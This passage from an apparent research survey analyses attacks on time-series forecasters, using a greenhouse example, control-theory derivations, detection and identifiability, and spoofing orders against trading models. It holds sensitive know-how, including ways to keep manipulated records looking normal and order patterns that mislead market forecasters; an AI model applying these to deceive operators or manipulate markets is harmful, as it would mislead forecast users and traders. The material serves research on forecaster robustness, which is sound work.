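In the greenhouse, A has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), C has rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.6), and B is (0, 1). Each multiplication by C moves the forecast one step ahead, so C²·X(t) contains the two-step forecast, 1.44 + 0.36·x(t).

Let V(t, X) be the lowest expected cost from time t onwards if the recent states are X. The derivation assumes that this cost always has the form

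V(t, X) = XᵀP(t)X + Xᵀq(t) + r(t)

for some matrix P, column q and number r, and then checks that the assumption holds. At time T no counted forecasts remain, so P, q and r are all zero. One step earlier, a push would change only x(T), which affects no forecast that counts, so the last push is zero too.

For every earlier step, the cost from time t onwards is the penalty for the forecast made at t, plus the lowest value over u of

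λu² + the expected value of V(t+1, AX + B(u + w))

If V(t+1, ·) has the assumed form, this expression is a parabola in u. The coefficient of u² is λ + BᵀPB, which is positive, so the parabola has a single lowest point. Setting its slope to zero gives the best push:

u(t) = −(2BᵀPA·X(t) + Bᵀq) / (2(λ + BᵀPB))

The P and q in this formula belong to time t+1. Putting the best push back into the cost leaves another expression of the same form, with

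P(t) = CᵀQC + AᵀPA − (AᵀPB)(BᵀPA) / (λ + BᵀPB)

q(t) = −2CᵀQτ + Aᵀq − (AᵀPB)(Bᵀq) / (λ + BᵀPB)

P and q on the right-hand side are again the values at time t+1. The matrix Q is zero except for the weight β in the entry that selects the next-step forecast, and τ holds the attacker's target in the matching entry. If the attacker also cares about forecasts further ahead, the first term of each formula becomes a sum over those forecasts, with powers of C in place of C.

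We can check the formula for the push on the greenhouse example. At hour 2, the last hour whose forecast counts, P is CᵀQC, which has rows (0.81, 0.54) and (0.54, 0.36), and q is (−4.86, −3.24). The formula then gives (1.44 − 0.36·x(1))/0.92, the same rule as before.

For programming the attack, the general derivation in the paper's appendix is a better source than the theorem in the main text, which has a stray Aᵀ in the first term of P(t). The same error appears in the version Chen and Zhu published at the AAAI conference in 2020. There is also a wrong sign in r(t), but it affects only the predicted cost, not the pushes.

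The disturbance appears only in r(t). It has zero mean, so its linear terms average out. Its squared term adds σ²BᵀPB at each step whatever the attacker does. Noise therefore raises the attacker's average penalty without changing the best push for a given state. An attacker on a linear environment needs only to observe the state and respond, without predicting the noise.

### When the greedy attack costs more than none

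In the greenhouse, a push helps both the forecast it targets and the next one, but in other environments it can help one forecast and harm the next.

Suppose each value in a series is 0.5 times the previous value minus 0.6 times the one before that, and the forecaster knows this rule exactly. The series starts at zero, the attacker wants every next-step forecast to be 1, and λ is 0.01. Without an attack, each forecast is 0 and adds 1 to the attacker's loss.

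The greedy attacker first raises the series to 1.92, which brings the forecast to 0.96. One step later, the value of 1.92 has a weight of −0.6 and lowers the next forecast, so the attacker needs a larger push to cancel it. That push then lowers the following forecast by even more. The series goes from 1.92 to 4.18, 6.78 and 9.78, and the pushes eventually grow by about 15% a step. The fifth step adds 1.60 to the attacker's loss, more than a step without an attack would add. After seven steps the attacker's total loss is 10.4, compared with 7 for no attack.

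Over a long run, an attacker who plans ahead does better by pushing this series down. Holding the series at −4.5 keeps the forecast at 0.45, with a loss of about 0.55 per step. A greedy attacker never finds this plan because the first push down makes the next forecast worse for the attacker.

Chen and Zhu found a similar failure in a simulated environment where each value depended on the previous three. Over 50 trials, the average cost was 133.9 without an attack, 11.5 with the optimal attack and 1,492 with the greedy one. Without an attack, the cost comes entirely from missed targets. The optimal attack reduced the total by 91%, even though its cost also includes the effort of altering the environment. The greedy attack's cost was 11 times that of no attack. With the coefficients they used, the greedy rule makes the series grow by about 19% at every step, so squared costs grow by about 42%.

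They also attacked a model of US gross national product (GNP), the total income earned by a country's residents. Here the greedy attack did almost as well.

| Environment | No attack | Optimal | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, three lags | 133.9 | 11.5 | 1,492 |
| US GNP (× 10⁻⁴) | 6.87 | 3.03 | 3.23 |

The optimal attack lowered the GNP cost by 56% and the greedy one by 53%. The absolute costs in the two rows aren't comparable, because each is in the squared units of its own series. Together with the greenhouse example, these results suggest that the value of planning depends on how the environment and the forecaster respond to a push over several steps. A risk estimate based on the greedy attack alone would be about right for GNP but far off for the simulated series.

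The GNP experiment shows the attack that the formula produces, but not that anyone could carry it out. An attacker would have to change the actual output of the American economy quarter after quarter, and the test penalizes this only with the same λu² term as in every other example.

### Environments that aren't linear

In many environments, the same push has different effects at different times. A heater running at full power can't add more heat, and extra cars slow traffic far more on a crowded road than on an empty one. The total future loss is then no longer quadratic, and in general no formula gives the best push.

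Chen and Zhu combine two standard methods from control engineering. In the outer one, model predictive control, the attacker plans a fixed number of steps ahead from the current state, makes only the first planned change to the environment, observes the result and plans again. Near the end of the attack, the planning window shrinks so that it never extends past the last forecast the attacker wants to influence.

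The inner method, the iterative linear quadratic regulator, finds each plan. It starts with a guess at the pushes, simulates the path they would produce, and replaces the environment's rule with a linear approximation around that path. It then solves this approximate problem exactly to get a correction to each push. It simulates the corrected path and repeats these steps until the corrections become very small.

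For example, suppose the heater's effect weakens as the push grows, so that a push of u takes the greenhouse from 2 degrees to √(4 + 5u). The attacker wants 3 degrees and faces no penalty for using more heat. At u = 0 the temperature rises by 1.25 degrees per unit of push, so the first straight-line estimate is u = 0.8. That push would give only 2.83 degrees, because the slope falls as u increases. Using the slope at u = 0.8, which is 0.88, the second estimate is 0.994, which gives 2.995 degrees. The third estimate is almost exactly 1.

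While planning, the attacker also treats all future disturbances as zero. This is harmless in a linear environment, where noise doesn't affect the best push. In a nonlinear environment, it can lead the attacker to choose a worse push, because an upward disturbance may have a larger effect than an equal downward one. Replanning at every step corrects some of the error, but neither method guarantees the best attack.

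*Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, also shows the value of looking ahead. It uses model predictive control to plan an attack that falsifies measurements. A collision-warning system combines camera and radar readings to estimate the distance and speed of the car ahead, then shows the driver a green, yellow or red light. The attacker could change the camera readings by a limited amount at each step, but could not change the radar readings. The goal was to change the light at a chosen moment without changing it beforehand.

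In a driving simulator, the attack worked when the attacker started 25 steps (1.25 seconds) early and failed without this preparation, probably because the size of each change was limited. One small false reading can't move the estimate far enough, but a series of them can, because the Kalman filter carries each error into the next estimate. Heat accumulates similarly in the greenhouse, but it changes the real temperature rather than an estimate of it.

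Ma, Sharp and colleagues also had to handle restrictions that the plain regulator doesn't include. Their attacker isn't allowed to report impossible distances or speeds, and sometimes no solution meets every requirement. They keep the problem solvable by letting the attacker miss some requirements in exchange for a penalty. An attacker who changes the environment needs similar restrictions because, for example, a heater can add warmth but can't remove it.

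### Learning the environment while attacking it

Chen and Zhu's black-box attacker has to estimate both the environment's rule and the forecaster's coefficients, a task that control engineers call system identification.

The attacker begins by doing nothing and recording the states and forecasts. With three lags and a buffer of 20 examples, this takes 22 steps. The attacker then fits a linear model of the environment by least squares, choosing the coefficients a₀ to aₚ that minimise the sum of

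[a₀ + a₁·x(t) + … + aₚ·x(t−p+1) + u(t) − x(t+1)]²

over the examples in the buffer. The push has no coefficient of its own, because the attacker already knows that each unit adds one unit to the next state. A second fit estimates the forecaster's coefficients from its published forecasts. The attacker treats both estimates as correct, calculates a plan with the regulator, makes the first push, and refits both models at the next step with the newest data.

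If the forecaster publishes next-step forecasts, its coefficients are as easy to find as Bob's were. They are harder to recover from longer forecasts, which depend on products of the coefficients. For example, an attacker who saw only two-step forecasts might find that they follow 1.44 + 0.36·x. Both 0.9 + 0.6·x and 3.6 − 0.6·x, applied twice, produce these forecasts. To raise the next-step forecast, the attacker would need to raise x under the first rule but lower it under the second, and could not tell which rule was correct from more two-step forecasts.

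Over 100 trials, the black-box attack had an average cost of 4.20, almost three times the 1.43 for an attacker with full knowledge. If these figures include the waiting period, part of the difference comes from targets the black-box attacker missed while collecting data, and that part would shrink in a longer attack.

A successful attack also gives the attacker poor data to learn from. If the attacker holds the greenhouse at 3 degrees by adding 0.5 every hour, the records fit the true rule, 1 + 0.5·x, but they fit equally well a rule under which the greenhouse returns to 2.5 degrees whatever its temperature was. Random disturbances help by varying the temperature slightly. Without them, the attacker might have to make some pushes purely to learn from the response, which the black-box method does not include.

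The black-box attacker can also use linear estimates when the environment or forecaster is nonlinear, because a linear fit to recent data can be close enough for the next few steps. For a forecaster that reads 96 past values, however, each fit would have 97 unknowns. The attacker would need at least 97 examples, and by the time it had collected them, the oldest might no longer describe how the forecaster responds.

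### Detection, feedback and other omissions

Chen and Zhu include no detector, and their attacker avoids attention only by keeping pushes small. That offers more protection than it might seem. In the greenhouse, the next temperature differs from the forecast by

0.1 − 0.1·x(t) + u(t)

apart from noise. When the forecaster is nearly right about the environment, the error it makes is close to the push itself, so a price on large pushes is also a price on large forecast errors. In the planned attack, the greenhouse turns out 0.73 degrees warmer than forecast at hour 1 and 0.27 degrees warmer at hour 2.

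But holding the greenhouse at 3 degrees makes the forecast 0.3 degrees too low every hour, and *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* warns attackers to avoid errors that are always in the same direction. An attacker could add the squared forecast error to the cost function. The problem would still be quadratic, so the same backward recursion would solve it. A strict limit on the alarm rate, like Anand and Pappas's, would need a different method.

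The example has also assumed so far that the forecast doesn't affect the greenhouse, but the grower makes forecasts in order to act on them. Suppose the grower opens the vents enough to cool the greenhouse by 0.5 degrees for each degree by which the forecast exceeds 2.1. At 3 degrees the forecast is 2.7, so the vents remove 0.3 degrees and the attacker needs 0.8 degrees of heat an hour, rather than 0.5, to hold the temperature. If the grower instead responded to a high forecast by adding 0.3 degrees, the attacker would need only 0.2.

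Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) gives the example of traffic, where drivers who hear of a jam may take another road. It proposes a forecaster that accounts for such responses. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, calls time series especially difficult because each prediction can influence the next observations in the same series. Neither paper concerns attackers. If people respond to forecasts in a fixed, linear way, an attacker who knows that response can include it in A and use the regulator as before. But people may stop responding once the forecasts have been wrong for a while.

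The effort penalty λu² is another simplification. It quadruples when a push doubles in size, doesn't depend on the hour, and adds up across separate pushes. Zhu lists this last assumption, additivity, among the limitations of treating attacks as control. It fails for a factory whose main expense is starting its machines, because running them for a second hour then costs much less than the first. The formula also allows pushes of any size in either direction.

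The state in these problems is a single number, and the forecaster in the white-box attacks is linear. The regulator could handle a state with many variables, such as the temperature and humidity in each part of a greenhouse, but an attacker would have many more coefficients to learn and might control only one heater. The experiments also favour the attacker with full knowledge, because the simulated environment exactly follows the equation used to plan the attack. No real economy follows a three-lag model that closely, and the experiments don't measure how quickly the attack becomes less effective as the model becomes less accurate.

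Later research has left most of these gaps open, and most attacks on forecasters still follow the image-style approach that Su and colleagues criticise. The closest successors to the state attack are in control engineering, where *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) considers a defender who learns to control a system by observing it. The attacker adds an input that depends on the system's state, and the defender mistakes the combined behaviour for the system's own and learns the wrong control rule. This environment attack has a lasting effect because it changes what the defender learns, whereas Chen and Zhu's forecaster never updates its coefficients.

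*Optimal Unpredictable Control for Linear Systems* (2025) reverses the roles by making the adversary the forecaster. The adversary knows exactly how the system works and has a record of its past outputs but doesn't see its inputs, so the system's owner can choose inputs that make the forecasts fail. A grid operator forecasting demand is in a similar position to the adversary when a factory doesn't announce its plans.

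## One forecaster attacked at the input, the sensor and the environment

An attacker could get a forecast of 2.7 degrees in the greenhouse by using a heater, making the thermometer read too high, or editing the reading on its way to the forecaster. The forecaster receives the same number in all three cases and makes the same forecast, but the attacks have different effects on the next temperature, the stored record and later forecasts.

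To compare the attacks, suppose there are no random disturbances. As before, the greenhouse temperature follows x(t+1) = 1 + 0.5·x(t), and the grower forecasts 0.9 + 0.6·x(t). Without an attack, the temperature stays at 2 degrees and the forecast is 2.1, an error of 0.1.

### The same forecast from three attacks

The forecaster has to read 3 to forecast 2.7. In the input attack, an intruder on the link between the grower's database and the forecasting software changes the 2 to a 3. The database still holds 2, and the greenhouse is still at 2 an hour later, so the forecast is 0.7 too high. In the sensor attack, the thermometer adds 1 to every reading, so the database holds 3 while the greenhouse stays at 2. In the environment attack, a heater warms the greenhouse to 3 and keeps it there. The table shows one forecast from each attack after the attack is under way.

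| Attack | Value read | Forecast | Next recorded value | Next true value | Error against record | Error against truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Input | 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sensor | 3 | 2.7 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Environment | 3 | 2.7 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A grower who checks forecasts against the database would see a much larger error under the input attack than under the sensor attack, although both forecasts are equally wrong about the actual conditions in the greenhouse.

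An attack that started suddenly would be easier to notice. The last forecast before the attack is 2.1, so a recorded value of 3 would give a forecast error of 0.9. An attacker at the heater or the thermometer can avoid this by raising the recorded values gradually. If each new value is 0.3 above its forecast, the record goes from 2 to 2.4, 2.64 and 2.78 and approaches 3, with no error larger than 0.3.

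### Two attacks that leave the same record

If the sensor and environment attacks start at the same hour, both produce the record 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on. An attacker can match any other record in the same way. If a(t) is the thermometer's error at hour t, a heater produces the same record by adding

u(t) = a(t+1) − 0.5·a(t)

Random disturbances wouldn't help the grower tell a heater attack from the matching thermometer attack, because they affect the greenhouse in the same way in both cases. A test that uses only this record and flags 90% of heater attacks will also flag 90% of the matching thermometer attacks.

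In control engineering, *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) distinguishes state attacks, which affect a system's dynamics, from output attacks, which corrupt its measurements. It calls an attack undetectable if the same measurements could have come from normal operation, and unidentifiable if they could have come from an attack on a different set of states or sensors of the same size or smaller. By these definitions, the greenhouse attacks are detectable but unidentifiable. Someone who knows the greenhouse's rule can see that a record of 3, 3, 3 is abnormal, because a greenhouse at 3 degrees should cool to 2.5, but can't tell from the record whether an attacker heated the greenhouse or falsified the readings.

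An attacker who controls both the heater and the thermometer can also avoid detection. The heater holds the greenhouse at 3 while the thermometer reads 1 degree too low, so the record stays at 2 and looks normal. The forecast also stays at 2.1, which is now 0.9 too low. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this kind of attack is possible exactly when the identification problem arises. Heating the greenhouse and raising the reading have the same effect on the record, so heating it while lowering the reading leaves the record unchanged.

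The grower might try an experiment, such as adding 1 degree of heat for an hour and watching the response. Pasqualetti and colleagues also prove that such experiments don't help in a linear system. Whether the greenhouse started at 2 or 3, the recorded temperature is 1 degree higher than it would have been without the added heat, then 0.5 and 0.25 degrees higher as the heat fades. The experiment could work in a real greenhouse if heat escapes disproportionately faster at higher temperatures. Otherwise the grower needs evidence from outside the record, such as a second thermometer.

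Statisticians face the same ambiguity with accidental errors. An additive outlier changes one recorded value, while an innovative outlier enters the process and affects later values too. Agostinelli (2026), in *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"*, points out that a contaminated series never has a unique explanation. One false reading of 3 in the greenhouse gives the record 2, 3, 2, 2. Adding 1 degree of heat and then removing 0.5 degrees an hour later gives the same record. Agostinelli recommends an explanation with few outliers, which here means the single false reading. This makes sense for accidents, but an attacker can choose changes whose simplest explanation is wrong. The limits of the attacker's equipment may be better evidence. For example, a heater alone could not have produced this record because it can't remove heat.

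The grower has to make the next forecast before any of this is clear. If the first reading of 3 is false, ignoring it gives a forecast of 2.1 when the true value is 2, an error of 0.1, while trusting it gives an error of 0.7. If the reading is true and the heater stays on, ignoring it gives an error of 0.9 and trusting it gives an error of 0.3. Ruckdeschel, Spangl and Pupashenko (2012) encountered the same conflict in satellite navigation for cars, in *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers*. A filter should damp an error that affects only one observation, but follow a real change in the system as quickly as possible. They note that nobody can tell the two apart immediately after a suspicious observation, so they design a separate filter for each case.

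### How long one change lasts

Suppose each attacker makes a single change and then stops. The table compares one edit to the input with one degree of added heat.

| Forecast made at | After one edit | Next true value | After one push of heat | Next true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 2.7 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Hour 2 | 2.1 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.25 |
| Hour 3 | 2.1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.125 |

The edit affects only one forecast, while the heat raises all three. Because the heat also raises the actual temperatures, the error under heating is never more than 0.2. One false thermometer reading has the same effect as the edit, because this forecaster uses only the latest value.

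A shock to the process can also make later values more variable without keeping their average high. *Robust tests for parameter change in conditionally heteroscedastic time series models* (2025) studies series whose variance depends on their own past. In such a series, one large trade could widen a forecaster's range of likely prices for days.

Persistence also helps the environment attacker hold the forecast at a chosen level. To get five forecasts of 2.7 in a row, the input attacker must change five values by 1, so the squared changes add up to 5. The environment attacker adds 1 degree and then 0.5 degrees four times, so the squared changes add up to 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. The environment attacker can reduce this total to 1.8 by starting an hour earlier and replacing the first push with pushes of 0.4 and 0.8 degrees, which also bring the greenhouse to 3 degrees. However, this raises one forecast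 before the attacker needs it.

The advantage depends on how much of each change carries over. If the greenhouse had the same resting temperature but kept 90% of any extra warmth each hour, the total without an early start would fall to 1.04. If it kept none, the total would be 5, the same as for the input attack. In a series where a rise tends to cause a fall half as large, the attacker would have to offset each fall, and the total would be 10. The advantage also depends on how we measure the changes. In the original example, the largest single change is 1 degree for both attackers, so neither would have an advantage if we limited only the size of each change.

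These totals do not show which attack takes less effort in practice. An intruder's main work is usually getting access, and after that, changing a number by 5 is no harder than changing it by 1. The heater, however, uses more energy for every extra degree. If we assume that effort is proportional to the squared change, the environment attack takes less effort only if a squared degree of heating takes less than 2.5 times as much effort as a squared degree of editing. That might be true in a small greenhouse. Nobody can heat all of Paris to mislead a forecaster of its temperatures, but raising a number in that forecaster's database by 1 degree is as easy as it is for the greenhouse.

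### The main differences

The differences in the example also apply to larger systems, with some exceptions. The table sets out the usual case.

| | Input attack | Sensor attack | Environment attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The database or the link to the forecaster | The sensor, its immediate surroundings or the source of a data feed | The process itself, often without a break-in |
| Timing | Any time before the forecaster reads the data; old values can change | When the sensor takes each reading | Before the sensor measures the state; the past is fixed |
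| What the budget limits | The size or number of edits | The size of false readings and the number of sensors | Money, energy, goods or physical capacity |
| Persistence | Until the edited values leave the window | Until the false readings leave the window | May carry over into later states |
| Others affected | Usually only users of that forecaster | Everyone who uses the readings | Anyone in the environment, including people who use no forecasts |
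| Forecast error | Usually rises | Usually rises, but may look smaller against the false record | May rise, fall or stay the same |
| Evidence | A mismatch between the altered data and another copy | A mismatch with other sensors, or damage to the device | Traces of the activity, such as energy bills or trades |

The effects of any of these attacks can last longer if the forecaster later trains on the affected data. An intruder who edits the database every hour can leave the same record as a faulty thermometer.

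Evidence of an attack depends on what else the operator can check, such as nearby sensors. No neighbouring station recorded a matching change during the Paris temperature spikes, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek newspaper article. In an environment attack, by contrast, every working sensor in the affected area should agree. The operator then has to find out who caused the change and why, and a factory may have an ordinary reason to run its machines at night.

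### When the attacked forecast comes true

Researchers usually measure a forecaster's robustness by how much its error rises under attack. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, use a performance score of

exp(1 − error under attack / normal error)

with a maximum of 1. A score of 1 means the attack did not increase the error, and a score near 0 means it increased the error greatly. In the greenhouse, the input attack raises the error from 0.1 to 0.7 and scores 0.002. Holding the greenhouse at 3 degrees raises the error only to 0.3 and scores 0.14.

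Suppose the attacker wants a forecast of 2.25 instead of 2.7. The heater adds 0.25 degrees, then 0.125 degrees every hour to hold the greenhouse at 2.25. The grower's rule forecasts 0.9 + 0.6 × 2.25 = 2.25. The attacker has raised the forecast from 2.1 to 2.25 and reduced the error from 0.1 to zero, so the forecaster gets a perfect score of 1.

The attacker can also make a forecast of 2.7 degrees come true. They heat the greenhouse to 3 degrees, wait for the forecast, and then add 0.2 degrees so that the greenhouse cools to 2.7 instead of 2.5.

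Heinrich and colleagues also score how close the forecast moves to the attacker's target, and they combine this with the performance score so that a low value on either gives a low total. In the example with a target of 2.25, the target score is practically 0 and so is the total. The combined score therefore reveals this attack, provided that whoever calculates it knows the target. In their own experiments, the two scores often fell together because the attacks changed only the wind speeds given to the forecaster, by up to about 0.5 metres per second, and not the power that turbines produced. When they pushed a forecast of Germany's wind power into the top quarter of its range, the performance score was 0.03 and the target score was 0.06.

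Some definitions of an adversarial attack exclude ones like holding the greenhouse at 2.25 degrees. Su and colleagues, for example, count a change as adversarial only if the forecaster's error is acceptable without it and unacceptable with it.

Testing an environment attack on recorded data can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a researcher adds the heater's effect to the input window but compares the forecast with the temperature originally recorded for the next hour. With the greenhouse held at 3 degrees, the researcher would report an error of 0.7, although the real error is 0.3. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* allows an attack to be measured against the truth, the clean forecast or the attacker's target. For an environment attack, the distance from the clean forecast is often the most useful measure because it shows how far the attacker moved the forecast, which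 here is 0.6. It doesn't measure the harm, which depends on what the grower does with the forecast.

Decisions based on accurate forecasts can be harmful even without an attacker. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Its model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get treatment. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the patients die sooner than they would have with treatment. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the model separates them at least as well as before. The hospital's own decision makes the prediction come true, whereas in the greenhouse the attacker does. In both cases, checking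 the predictions against later outcomes would not reveal the harm. Similarly, a grid operator may forecast demand accurately but pay more because a factory created some of that demand on purpose.

### Is an environment attack only a constrained input attack?

One objection is that environment attacks don't need a separate theory. The forecaster reads only numbers, so any effect of the heater reaches it as some change δ to the input window. A researcher could work out which changes a heater can produce and then search for the best input attack among them. In the greenhouse this limit is simple. A heater can't cool, and half of any extra warmth remains after an hour, so each change must be at least half as large as the one before:

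δ(t+1) ≥ 0.5·δ(t)

Research on classifiers supports part of this argument. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) separates attacks that alter a model's input features from attacks that alter the real object those features describe. It concludes that if the feature limits capture every real-world limit, an attacker can produce every permitted input in reality.

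Writing down those limits can be hard. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, studied attackers who modify malicious Android apps to evade a classifier. The modified app still has to work, look plausible and survive any processing before the classifier sees it. Code added to change one feature often changes others, which they call side-effect features. Similarly, a greenhouse heater lowers the relative humidity as it warms the air, so a forecaster that reads both temperature and humidity receives both changes. These are still changes to the input, though, and a researcher could include them in the limits.

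The objection is correct for a single forecast from a single window. An input attack that makes the same changes to the window as the heater will produce the same forecast, but not necessarily the same outcome. In the greenhouse, raising the input by 1 degree raises the forecast by 0.6 and doesn't affect the next temperature, so the error changes by 0.6. A degree of real heat also raises the next temperature by 0.5, so the error changes by only 0.1. A search for the edit that causes the largest error would therefore overestimate the heater's effect on the error sixfold.

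The attacker can also use the heater to make a forecast wrong without changing its input. If the grower reads 2 degrees and forecasts 2.1, and the attacker then adds 1 degree of heat, the next temperature is 3 and the forecast is wrong by 0.9. The input window did not change, so δ is zero, and an input attack with the same δ would have no effect.

Later windows also differ, because real heat carries over into them, while an edit to a single request affects only that request. If the grower opens the vents in response to a high forecast, the input attack leads them to cool a greenhouse that was not too warm.

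The same sequence of changes also requires different amounts of effort from an attacker who alters the input and one who alters the environment. Suppose an attacker has raised one value from 2 to 3 degrees and is deciding whether to raise the next one too. Raising it doubles the input attacker's sum of squared changes from 1 to 2. An attacker who can heat and cool the greenhouse needs a push of 0.5 to keep it at 3 or −0.5 to return it to 2, so the sum of squared pushes is 1.25 either way. Pierazzi and colleagues similarly found that a cap on changes to the features is less relevant when the attacker has to modify a real program.

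A researcher could repair the reduction by requiring the changes to be consistent across all windows, letting them alter the future values, and penalizing the heat needed to produce them. The resulting problem would include the rule for the greenhouse and the penalty for each push. It could still be called a constrained input attack, but it would have the same solution as the control problem that Chen and Zhu solve.

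The repair also requires knowledge that past windows may not contain. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study people who change their behaviour to get a better score from a classifier. Suppose a company prefers job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who do more of it raise both their score and their skill, which the paper calls improvement. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra work raises only the score, which the paper calls gaming. Miller and colleagues show that telling the two apart generally requires knowing what causes what.

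In their framework, holding a greenhouse at 3 degrees would count as changing the outcome, and biasing its thermometer would count as gaming. Neither term implies that the act is good or bad. Which one happens can depend on how difficult each is. In one of their examples, the classifier uses only a feature that has no effect on the outcome, yet people still change the outcome because changing a real cause along with the feature is easier than changing the feature alone. Similarly, an attacker may heat a greenhouse because a fan heater is easier to get than access to the thermometer, even though the forecaster uses only the thermometer's readings.

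## Environment attacks in markets, networks, power grids and traffic

An outsider can change some environments by taking part in them. Anyone with a brokerage account can place an order that other traders will see, a phone owner can add traffic to a mobile network, and a driver can slow traffic on a road. Other people may respond, which can strengthen or cancel the effect on a forecast. Many experiments replay recorded data, so they don't capture this response.

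### Orders that every trader sees

A stock exchange's order book lists how many shares traders are offering to buy or sell at each price. Automated traders use it to forecast price moves a few seconds ahead. Placing an order changes the book itself, and the exchange reports that change accurately to everyone. Spoofing means placing orders to fake supply or demand, often intending to cancel them. It has been illegal in the United States since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

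Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, searched for orders that would make a forecasting model predict wrongly. Their models take one minute of the size-weighted average price, recorded every hundredth of a second, and predict whether it will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. This is the average of the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares listed at each.

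For example, if the book lists orders to buy 100 shares at $9.99 and to sell 100 at $10.01, the average is $10.00. If an attacker offers to buy another 100 shares at $9.99, the average falls to about $9.997. It falls even though the attacker has added demand, because the extra shares give more weight to the lower price.

The attacker can add whole shares at any of the 20 listed prices but can't remove other traders' orders or add new prices. The attacker's orders can be worth at most $100,000 in total. Each order stays in the book until a trade takes place at its price, and the simulation then counts it as filled. The table shows how often three kinds of forecaster were right. A random guess would be right 33.3% of the time.

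| Stock | Forecaster | No attack | Random orders | Chosen orders | Average value of chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford | Feed-forward network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | Feed-forward network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
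| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

Results for General Electric were close to those for Ford. Nvidia was harder to attack because a share cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer shares were traded. An attacker who can add only whole shares therefore has to change the average in coarse steps.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the forecasters withstand random orders, even with a budget of over $2 million. But the forecasters were only slightly better than guessing to begin with, and completely scrambled answers would still be right a third of the time. On Ford, random orders erased the feed-forward network's advantage over guessing. The chosen orders, by contrast, pushed the forecasters' accuracy well below that of random guessing.

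The attack cost less than $1 on average, before fees, because other traders seldom filled the orders and prices rose about as often as they fell. The attacker still needs enough money to cover the orders, and the figure doesn't include the risk of prosecution.

### Orders chosen in advance

To choose these orders, the attacker had to know the forecaster's parameters, the whole minute of data and the price change that followed. Goldblum and colleagues call this entirely unrealistic, so they also used past data to compute one fixed sequence of orders meant to produce a chosen forecast, such as a fall, and applied it unchanged to new data. The table gives the share of Ford forecasts that switched to the attacker's choice, counting only those that had been correct and different from that choice.

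| Forecaster attacked | Orders computed on the linear model | Orders computed on the feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Feed-forward network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The orders made up only about 1% of the shares in the book. They worked best on the LSTM, although neither sequence of orders was computed on it. The LSTM had seemed fairly robust to the first attack, probably because the attacker could learn little from its gradients.

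To make the model forecast a fall, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Goldblum and colleagues describe this as faking downward momentum. However, sell orders raise the size-weighted average, so the last orders push it up at the end of the minute. The model is therefore more likely predicting that the average will return to normal, which is how they explain the pattern elsewhere in the paper.

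The experiment adds the orders to recorded books and keeps the recorded price change as the correct answer. On a real exchange, other traders could react, and the attacker's orders would also affect the average being forecast. If the attacker who lowered the average to $9.997 cancelled the order after the forecast, the average would return to $10.00, and a forecast of a rise would be correct. The attacker's changes are possible in a real market, but the experiment scores them as an input attack.

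### Markets that react

*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) uses a simulated market in which other traders react. The market has 40 investors and a market maker, a trader who always offers both to buy and to sell. The attacker trains a simple model to predict the next price move, uses FGSM to find the prices in the order book at which to change the quantity, and places a one-lot order at each. Where the change would require removing orders, the attacker instead places an order on the opposite side.

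The attack cut the market maker's average profit to 67% of its normal level, but random orders of the same size cut it to 71%. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, in the simulation's currency, and the investors benefited. The market maker in this test follows a fixed rule instead of using a trained forecaster. It raises its prices by 10% if the order book contains more shares to buy than to sell, and lowers them by 10% if it contains fewer. When the two sides are nearly equal, one extra lot can change which is larger, which may explain why random orders did almost as much harm as the attack.

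*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) gives better evidence that spoofing can be profitable. It describes a simulated market with 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast traders who predict short-term price moves from the order book. Over 1,160 simulated days, with various settings, the spoofer made a profit and the fast traders lost money. Larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit.

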